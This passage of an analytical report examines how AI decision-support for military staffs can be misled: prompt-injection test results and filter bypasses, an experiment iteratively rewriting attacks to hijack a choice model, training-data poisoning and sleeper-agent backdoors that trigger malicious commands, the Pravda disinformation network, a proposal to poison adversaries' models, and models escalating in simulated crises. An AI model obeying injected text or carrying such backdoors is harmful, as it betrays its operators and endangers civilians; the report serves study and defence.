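The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests that Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, includes both kinds of test. The security company Gray Swan ran the fixed test, which it had developed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. It selected 1,804 public-competition attacks that had worked on many models and applied them in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the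 figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most other models were between 24% and 53%.

The other tests in the card used attacks that somebody had developed against the test scenarios or against an older model:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | What the attacks were developed on | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share with added safeguards |
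|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | The same scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | The same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic runs a separate filter for requests that might help hackers, and when it flags one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the coding test. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safety measure therefore introduced the weak point, a replacement model that the user might not know about.

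The share of successful attempts can also make a defence look better than it is. With the safeguards on, only 12.80% of the coding attacks worked, but at least one worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more for an agent that could do irreversible damage.

Anthropic calls this test permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact task or get 200 attempts at it. That is a fair point about classified networks, but an enemy can still make many attempts by leaving many documents to be found.

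Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks involving a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰). The measured figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards, apparently because attacks succeeded within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost never in others.

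Maven's users now work with models from OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic's figures for its own models do not apply to Maven. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections cannot be compared with Gray Swan's results without knowing the number of attempts it is based on.

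Newer models seem to be improving. On every injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But Opus 5 failed in 90.93% of attempts in the adaptive coding test without safeguards, so Opus 5.5 could still have a high failure rate.

A system may still be unsafe even if few attacks on it succeed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to manipulate one assistant failed. Willison accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but advised against using a model where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

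A more basic limitation of all these figures is that Gray Swan's fixed test counts harmful actions, such as sending out private data, destroying files or moving money, which researchers can check fairly easily. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a hidden passage would bias an intelligence summary.

An enemy may not need to inject instructions to mislead a model. Zhurekbay and colleagues misled GPT-5.5 by planting false "updates" that contained no instructions. Training a model to reject hidden commands does not train it to doubt false information that seems plausible.

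### A model that can only choose from a list

One possible precaution is to have the model choose from a list of permitted actions instead of writing free text. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested this in September on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. Jev takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns its choice and a probability for each option.

The researchers adapted 510 civilian cases from an existing collection of injection tests, combining 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks. In each case, a user has made a request and a software tool has returned a result containing the attacker's text. Jev must then finish the user's task, call the same tool again, or do what the attacker wants. The list of permitted actions includes all three, so it does not rule out the harmful one.

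The original attacks raised the average probability of the attacker's option by 4.3 percentage points, but Jev chose that option in only 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). Adding five options to the list changed little, with 8 successes. A stock phrase that strengthens attacks on some text-generating models reduced the successes to zero. An attack that works on one kind of model may therefore fail on another.

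Wu and Lim then gave the attacker a considerable advantage, a program that rewrote each attack up to 24 times and kept the changes that raised the probability Jev reported. An attack counted as a validated success if its final text produced the attacker's choice in at least three of five new runs. The average of the highest probabilities found during rewriting rose from 4.3% to 8.4%, and validated successes rose from 9 to 18, or 3.5% of cases.

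The attacks thus often shifted the probabilities without changing the decision. To find out when the decision did change, Wu and Lim measured the margin (the probability of the safe option minus that of the attacker's option) with the original attack in place, before any rewriting. They also separated cases in which the attack was part of a larger text from those in which it made up most of the text.

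| Margin before rewriting | Attack inside a larger text | Attack makes up most of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The contrast between 12 of 12 and 1 of 468 overstates how well a small margin predicts success. Nine of the 18 attacks that succeeded in the end had already succeeded before the rewriting. The attacker's option was already ahead in those cases, which makes the margin negative and puts them in the first row almost by definition. All 13 successes inside larger texts also involved the same attacker goal, an emergency dispatch, so something peculiar to that goal may explain part of the pattern. Wu and Lim present this analysis as exploratory.

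In the four successes with larger margins in the right-hand column, the attacker had written about 85–91% of the text in the tool's result. A headquarters could face a similar risk if planted documents fill most of a search result.

The study covers one version of one product, and it measures which action Jev selected, not whether the action would have worked. It does not compare Jev with text-generating models, so the 3.5% figure is not evidence that a fixed list of options is safer.

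### Close decisions

Whatever the weaknesses of that analysis, simple arithmetic explains why a small margin should matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gives probabilities to three options for the two-storey building, and a hidden instruction moves 0.08 of probability from watching it to using artillery.

| Option | Clear case, before | Clear case, after | Close case, before | Close case, after |
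|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Jam the radios | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Artillery | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The same instruction leaves the recommendation unchanged in the clear case and reverses it in the close one. Each unit of probability that moves from the leading option to the attacker's option narrows the gap twice, once from each side:

new margin = old margin − 2 × probability moved

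The recommendation changes when the amount moved is more than half the original margin. The attacker would have to move more than 0.03 in the close case, where the margin is 0.06, and more than 0.34 in the clear case, where it is 0.68. Shifts that large are possible. In some of Wu and Lim's cases where the attacker controlled most of the text, rewriting raised the attacker's probability by up to 0.38.

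A staff is also most likely to want advice on close decisions. If the drone video plainly showed a school, nobody would need a model to compare the options. An enemy can make a decision closer by ordinary means, such as staging ambiguous activity around the building.

A staff could respond by having a person examine every recommendation with a narrow margin. In the example, artillery leads by only 0.10 after the attack, so the rule would catch it. Wu and Lim's results give the rule some support, because after the rewriting Jev chose the attacker's option with high confidence in only 5 of 2,550 runs, all from the same case. However, the staff would also have to review close decisions that no attacker had influenced. The rule also requires a system that reports usable probabilities, and an LLM that writes three courses of action as prose may not provide any.

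### Defences and their costs

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and no authority for text inside a document. Wu and Lim describe two methods of this kind. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate parts of a structured input and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction part. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow an injected one.

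OpenAI has automated part of this work by training a model to find successful attacks and using those attacks to make its other models more resistant (*GPT-Red*, 2026). The company adds that the common tests are now largely too easy for its latest models, so a good score on them is no longer strong evidence that a model can resist attacks.

Training a model to ignore hidden instructions takes little work from the user, since the protection comes with the model, but it leaves the armed forces dependent on the developer. It makes the model more likely to ignore such instructions but does not guarantee that it will, and a headquarters that changes models has to measure how reliably the new one does so.

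Filters can inspect the text a model receives or the actions it tries to take. Anthropic uses one filter to flag document text that looks like an injected instruction and another to block dangerous tool actions. With both in place, no attack succeeded in the 110 browsing scenarios. In the adaptive coding test, the text filter alone cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 only from 19.47% to 15.76%.

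The main drawback of filters for intelligence staffs would probably be false alarms. Captured orders are full of commands, and a filter that treats commands as suspicious might remove the documents the staff most wants to see. Loosening the filter would keep more of these documents but also let more attacks through. Developers' tests on coding and web browsing do not show how strict a filter should be for military documents.

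A more radical approach separates the component that reads untrusted text from the component that chooses actions. One model reads the captured ledger, but it has no tools and can return only values in a fixed format, such as a date, a pair of coordinates or one of five building types. A second component receives the officer's request and chooses which steps to take, but never receives the ledger's wording. Ordinary code passes the values between them and checks that the officer's request allows each step.

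This goes further than the list of options in Wu and Lim's experiment, where Jev could choose only permitted actions but still read the attacker's text while choosing. With full separation, an instruction in the ledger to delete a database never reaches anything that can delete one. The protection does not depend on the model recognising the instruction as hostile, so new wording does not defeat it if the code has no errors.

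Strict separation makes an agent less flexible. Much of an agent's value comes from changing its plan in response to what it reads. For example, an agent that found a mention of a courier's vehicle in an old report could then search the drone detections for that vehicle. Under strict separation, it could do so only if somebody had foreseen that step and allowed it. Each exception that restores some of this flexibility gives the contents of documents more influence over the agent's actions.

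Separation also does not make the values correct. If the ledger's hidden passage causes the reading model to classify the command post as a school, the entry passes the format check because "school" is a valid building type. The second component would then follow the officer's request exactly, use only permitted tools, and leave an enemy headquarters off the target list. A plain lie in the ledger would produce the same entry without any injection.

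The same happens if the entry instead lists a school as a command post. When the officer has asked for options against command posts, proposing artillery is an authorised action, so the code does not stop it. Someone has to compare the entry with evidence that the ledger's author did not control to discover that the building is a school.

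## Models altered through their training data

A false ledger planted in the document store of an AI decision-support system affects the model's answers only until an officer deletes it. False material in training data has a more lasting effect, because training on it makes small changes to the model's parameters, and deleting the original documents does not undo them. Every copy of the model contains these changes, including copies on air-gapped networks, so one successful attack can reach every headquarters that uses the model.

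The damage may also stay hidden if the altered data trains in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If the trigger were the name of an enemy brigade, the model could do well on every test that did not mention the brigade and then describe the brigade's command posts as schools. No public experiment appears to have produced such a subtle backdoor in a military system. The evidence comes from civilian laboratories, and most of it concerns much cruder behaviour.

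*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the victim unknowingly trains a model on corrupted data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over the finished model. An army that downloads a model faces both risks.

### Where the false material gets in

Developers first train an LLM on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish on the web, but most pages never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments left under other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. In simulations,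 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove unsuitable pages:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training data. Automated posting could reach that number, but the researchers never posted on a real site, and bot protections would make success less likely. They also took their filters from a single openly published system, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

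Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen collection of text. For a military model, this might consist of old intelligence reports, orders and doctrine. An outsider cannot post to such a collection, but it may include papers the enemy planted for capture or old reports based on an undiscovered deception. The people who prepare the data are another risk. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

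False material can enter a model through operator feedback used in later updates. Scale AI, for example, said it would keep adjusting Donovan based on user ratings. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in an experiment that poisoning human feedback can plant a backdoor. An enemy would probably need an accomplice with an account to do this to Donovan.

An enemy might also influence the ratings by deceiving honest operators. If staff believe the staged antenna is real, they may rate the answer "probable command post" highly and mark down an answer that called the evidence weak. The next model update could then spread the mistake to other headquarters. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

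### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch at four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents taught the model to produce random text after a certain phrase. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and runs with more or less clean text.

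The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger phrase indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

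The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the data, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to correct the response. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

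The experiment does not show that 250 documents could alter a model's strategic judgement, because producing gibberish after a phrase is only one fixed response to one cue. To make a model favour artillery or underrate a brigade, an attacker would have to change how it weighs many kinds of evidence, in situations that no planted document describes. The training data also contains much honest military writing that would counteract the change.

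The team also tested the pretrained models before the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Gibberish is also easy to notice, so a staff that received a page of random words about the two-storey building would stop using the model. Losing the model in the middle of a battle could do harm, but it would not lead anyone to shell a school.

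### Harder behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour in October. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three small models, then used only clean data to train each one into an agent that operates a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to produce a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the agent produced this command at least once in 32 tries.

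| Model size (parameters) | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived all the later training, and larger models were more vulnerable. When the tasks did not include the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. But a dose of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full dose. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at low doses.

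A harmful command therefore seems to require far more planted text than gibberish does, at least if the attacker wants it to work often. The command is still a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could implant equally durable behaviour that adapts to the situation.

The experiment by Graf and colleagues came closer to testing judgement. They planted short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave the favoured answer the higher probability. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this share rose from 52.5% to 63.7% without any trigger when the planted texts made up 0.001% of the training data. Their description of the training implies that the planted texts came to about 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), not much more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents.

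Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, leaving its preference for the favoured company at 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Larger models kept less of the bias after this training, whereas larger models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues kept more of the backdoor. The trigger may explain the difference, because ordinary training conversations can correct a general preference but rarely include the trigger, so the model's response to it doesn't change. Neither team tested a preference that appears only with a trigger, which is what an enemy would want.

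*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks in which poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens degraded a medical model's answers. Giving medical advice resembles intelligence analysis more than producing gibberish does. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. The figure of 250 poisoned documents therefore applies to particular models and one simple behaviour, and planners should not treat it as a general threshold.

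### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

The best-known work on hidden behaviour dates from 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes these as models that behaved helpfully during evaluation but switched to harmful behaviour on a cue such as the current year. *SilentCall* (2026) notes in its review of the field that the behaviour persisted through safety training. Hubinger's team deliberately added the backdoors after pretraining, so the study did not show that an outsider could plant one through the web.

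Ordinary tests of ability do not reveal backdoors either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Researchers have since developed methods that look for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one method and tests it on a reconstructed sleeper agent based on Llama 2. This model repeats a hateful phrase whenever a prompt begins with a special deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play with archaic characters.

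A military tester could use such a clue to decide where to look, for example at prompts about one brigade. However, both triggers had a recognisable meaning, and the researchers chose the Shakespeare example for that reason. A meaningless string of characters may have no similar phrases for the method to find.

Hu and colleagues recommend inspecting an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. This works when the backdoor issues a command to download a program, but not when it produces a plausible sentence about a building, because that harmful output looks like normal work.

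### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-documented case of a state-aligned campaign apparently aimed at language models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard's report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Few people seem to read the sites, one of which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, called the apparent strategy of targeting language models "LLM grooming".

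Sadeghi and Blachez reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputed this finding. It criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using obscure ones, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more recent data from an experiment run with NewsGuard.

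| Test | Date | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published March 2025 | 10 chatbots about 15 false stories from the network | Repeated false claims 33% of the time |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 questions, 416 answers in all | 5% supported disinformation; 8% cited Pravda sites |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | Debunked about three-quarters |

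The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites in the April 2025 test, 14 were to NewsGuard's own highly specific questions and 20 were to questions about details found only in Pravda stories. The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce. Lawfare adds that propagandists exploit such voids deliberately, so the lack of reliable coverage and the campaign can both contribute. The 5% figure offers little reassurance to a headquarters, because its questions about a small occupied town are narrow and few reliable outlets cover the subject.

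The measured effects seem to come mainly from live search. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually just retrieved it, and Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of the network infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". The timing also makes training an unlikely explanation for the early results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots that researchers tested in spring 2025 can therefore have learned little from Pravda articles in Common Crawl, although developers also collect web pages themselves.

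It is unclear whether newer models have learned from the 40,000 pages. DFRLab tests for this by giving a model the opening of an article and checking whether it completes the rest. It used Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But it failed to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, so a text's presence there does not guarantee that a model learns it. A model that can reproduce an article may also still identify it as false when asked about it.

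Graf and colleagues found that ordinary instruction training removed most of a planted preference, so DFRLab's warning that only a full retraining can remove such material from a model is too strong. DFRLab also overstates the danger shown by the 250-document experiment, which produced gibberish, not pro-Russian opinions.

Developers can also filter the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions. Even with the sites blocked, the same stories can still enter the data through the outlets Pravda copies or pages that cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* discusses Wikipedia as one such route.

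Ordinary state media may affect training more than Pravda does. A study in *Nature*, reported by NPR, found that models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Intelligence staff often have to work in the enemy's language, where this influence is strongest, but NPR and the April 2025 study tested chatbots only in English.

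### A proposal to poison adversaries' models

In a June 2025 Lieber Institute post, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to covertly poison adversaries' AI. He bases his legal argument on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. Title 50 defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US openly acknowledging its role. The president must make a formal finding to authorise such action, and Congress must be notified. Conti reasons that corrupting a foreign army's AI fits the definition because it influences military conditions and can remain deniable. Intelligence agencies could lead, with technical support from the military, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

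Conti also relies on a Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, but concedes that it does not define specific cyber techniques, so the manual supports the argument only indirectly. The argument is mainly about which American officials could approve such an operation, which is a separate question from whether it would be lawful under international law. Conti proposes applying the principles of the law of armed conflict in peacetime as a matter of policy, without claiming that the United States is legally required to do so.

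According to the post, the surest way to poison a model is through a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme, though this is also the hardest and riskiest way. Its examples are mostly image-recognition and reconnaissance systems that misidentify vehicles or terrain. It contains no evidence that poisoning could reliably change a language model's advice.

A serious objection to planting documents on the public web is that they could also affect civilian systems. An agency cannot choose who trains on the documents, and American developers collect text from the same web. Conti proposes targeting only military systems and using triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. The experiments give mixed support for the idea that backdoors can be controlled this precisely. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained almost never misbehaved without the trigger, but the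 file-path trigger also worked with paths that did not appear in the planted documents. *SilentCall* found that a backdoor stopped depending on its trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Even a backdoor confined to a military system could kill civilians by causing the system to choose the wrong target. Conti accepts that the adversary might then blame the United States. Conti also expects some adversaries to keep using corrupted systems and counts their degraded performance as an American advantage, although the same errors would endanger people living near the targets.

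On retaliation, Conti writes that adversaries are already developing such attacks and that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If that is right, American restraint would not prevent an attack. But an American operation that became public would make it harder for the United States to object if another state poisoned the data behind Maven or Donovan.

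## From a false picture to harmful advice

A wrong belief about the two-storey building does harm only if it makes a bad option look like the best one. How easily that happens depends on how the staff values each outcome.

Suppose the headquarters has to choose between shelling the building and watching it for another day. These invented values express what it would gain or lose:

| Option | The building is a command post | It is not |
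|---|---|---|
| Artillery | +10 | −40 |
| Keep watching | +2 | +2 |

Destroying a real command post helps, but shelling a house full of civilians does four times as much harm as that does good. Watching brings in a little information either way. If p is the probability that the building is a command post, the expected value of artillery is

10 × p − 40 × (1 − p) = 50p − 40

Artillery beats watching when 50p − 40 is greater than 2, which means when p is greater than 42 ÷ 50, or 84%.

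The staff put the probability at 88% when it treated the three reports about the building as independent, and at 31% when it recognised them as copies of one report. At 88%, the expected value of artillery is about +4, so a system that correctly weighs the options recommends it. At 31%, the expected value is about −25, and the system recommends watching. If the staff overlooks the copying, it fires because it expects to gain 2 points over watching, when it should expect to lose about 27. Every step after the miscount is sound, so a reviewer who checks only the choice between the options will find no mistake.

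### Pushing the estimate across the line

An enemy who can guess the 84% threshold only has to push the staff's estimate past it. A probability of 84% means odds of 5.25 to 1, and the staff starts at 1 to 9, so false reports must multiply the odds by about 47. If each report multiplies the odds by four, two are too few (16) and three are enough (64). A fourth would not change the recommendation and would give the staff another chance to discover the forgery. If two honest, independent reports have already raised the estimate to 64%, one planted report is enough.

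An enemy needs even less planted evidence to protect a real command post. If the system puts the probability that the site is a command post at 88%, the enemy has to cut the odds by only about a quarter to return the recommendation to watching, and a few children's bicycles in the yard might be enough to do that.

The enemy can also move the line by lying about something other than what the building is.

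| What the staff comes to believe | Value that changes | Artillery is best above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 84% |
| If the building is a command post, it will direct an attack tonight | Watching a real post: −20 instead of +2 | 58% |
| The building stands empty at night | Shelling the wrong building: −5 instead of −40 | 47% |

With two honest reports and an estimate of 64%, either of these lies changes the advice from watching to shelling.

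An enemy can infer the other side's limits on strikes from what it has struck and spared, and sometimes from leaked documents. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a published example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An American strike that planners expected to kill 30 civilians counted as high-risk and needed approval from the secretary of defence or the president. An enemy who knew that number could have kept more civilians near a command post to force the decision up to that level and gain time.

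A language model that drafts courses of action in prose may never calculate a probability, but its choices still imply a threshold for acting. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how confident models have to be before they act alone instead of referring a decision to a human. The thresholds of two small versions of GPT-5 differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two sizes of Qwen3.5 by 25, so a headquarters that replaces its model may also change how much evidence the system needs before it recommends firing. The models made nearly optimal decisions when the researchers told them how serious each kind of mistake would be and let them reason for longer. However, the tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions. A good threshold also does not correct a false estimate, so even a perfect decision-maker would shell the house if it believed the 88% estimate.

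### Four kinds of harmful advice

The most obvious harm from a kinetic action is a strike on the wrong target. This can happen without deception. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and in 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. A deceiver can choose which wrong building is hit and have a camera ready to film it. Decoys also use up ammunition. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that Russia had fired cruise missiles at wooden copies of rocket launchers. Artillery that fires at a decoy reveals its position.

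Confusion about identity can lead forces to fire on their own side. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that all six crew members survived. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported that in June three Iranian pilots, their faces hidden, said on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 jets into the area to attack an American camp. Iran has an obvious interest in that account. If it is true, the intrusion did more damage through the defenders' mistake than many direct attacks would have. The incident is evidence about friendly fire in crowded airspace, not about language models.

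False intelligence can also draw troops into an ambush. In AD 9, according to Roman accounts, the Germanic chief Arminius, who had served Rome, encouraged the Roman general Varus to march against a distant uprising. Varus trusted him, and the route led three legions into a trap. A planning tool that generates routes, as AIP did in Palantir's demonstration, could also send troops into an ambush if a planted report described a road as clear.

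All of these kinetic harms therefore have historical precedents in which people believed false or mistaken intelligence. We infer that a language model would turn the same intelligence into a recommendation. WARBENCH makes this plausible, since Li and colleagues found that models planned far worse from contradictory reports.

In cyber defence, a system may wrongly advise blocking something the headquarters needs. If a threat feed lists the address of the staff's own map server as hostile, a system that acts on the feed will cut the staff off from its maps. An honest error caused similar damage in April 2010, when an update from the antivirus company McAfee wrongly flagged a core Windows file as a virus and disabled computers around the world. The laboratory attack by Lan and colleagues on antivirus engines makes it credible that an attacker could cause such damage deliberately, but no public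 case involves a military language model.

A system advising on a cyberattack can also identify the wrong attacker. The Olympic Destroyer malware contained forged clues pointing to North Korea. If a state had responded by attacking North Korean networks, it would have left the real attackers alone. Nobody is known to have retaliated, so this harm is inferred from the documented forgery.

A messaging campaign can do harm by answering a rumour that hardly anyone has heard. Suppose the enemy brigade uses a few hundred fake accounts to claim that the headquarters' troops have poisoned the town's wells. The LLM finds many posts, reports that more and more residents believe the claim, and drafts a public denial. The denial then spreads the story to people who had never seen it. A language model that reads posts and articles can easily mistake a large number of them for a large audience. For example,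 the Pravda network has published millions of articles but seems to have few human readers.

Some campaigns appear to seek replies that make them more visible. A pro-Russian operation that researchers named Operation Overload sent its own fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate. This is a precedent for using the tactic on people, but nobody appears to have tested whether language models recommend replies that make a staged campaign more visible.

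The last kind of harm is inaction. An enemy that repeatedly stages preparations for an attack teaches the staff to ignore them. Suppose a certain kind of radio traffic is at first 20 times as likely before an attack as on a quiet day, and the odds of an attack are 1 to 20 before the staff hear it. Hearing the traffic raises the probability of an attack to 50%. After many staged alarms, the traffic is only twice as likely before an attack, and hearing it raises the probability only to 9%. In the spring of 1973, Israel went on alert against an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October, its intelligence service interpreted the real preparations as an exercise until shortly before the war began.

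Language models have made a similar mistake in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play rival leaders, each of whom announced a move and could then make a different one. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly announced stronger moves than it made. Gemini 3 Flash cited that record and forecast a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on that turn. Gemini reasoned correctly from a pattern that its opponent then broke, and the Egyptian exercises worked the same way.

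### Language models in simulated crises

Payne's games belong to a series of experiments on how models behave when told they face a threat. The researchers wrote the crisis descriptions, and no outsider planted data in them. None of the experiments shows an adversary steering a fielded system.

The series, now mainly of historical interest, began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested each model ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

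All five models escalated at the start, and none moved significantly towards peace overall. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions. They made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

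The scoring makes the models look somewhat more warlike than their actions were. A peaceful gesture counted −2, military posturing +4 and a nuclear attack +60, so a nation needed two peaceful gestures to cancel one act of posturing. A nation could therefore have a positive score even if most of its actions were not hostile.

Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

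However, small changes to the set-up can have large effects. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting, which took fewer than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800, reduced the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, reduced the score by 48%. The experiment covered one model, with ten runs for each change, and did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims.

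Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if a few dozen words from the user can halve escalation, as they found, a few dozen words in an enemy's document might increase it, a possibility they did not test.

### Strikes on civilians in Red Lines and Grey Zones

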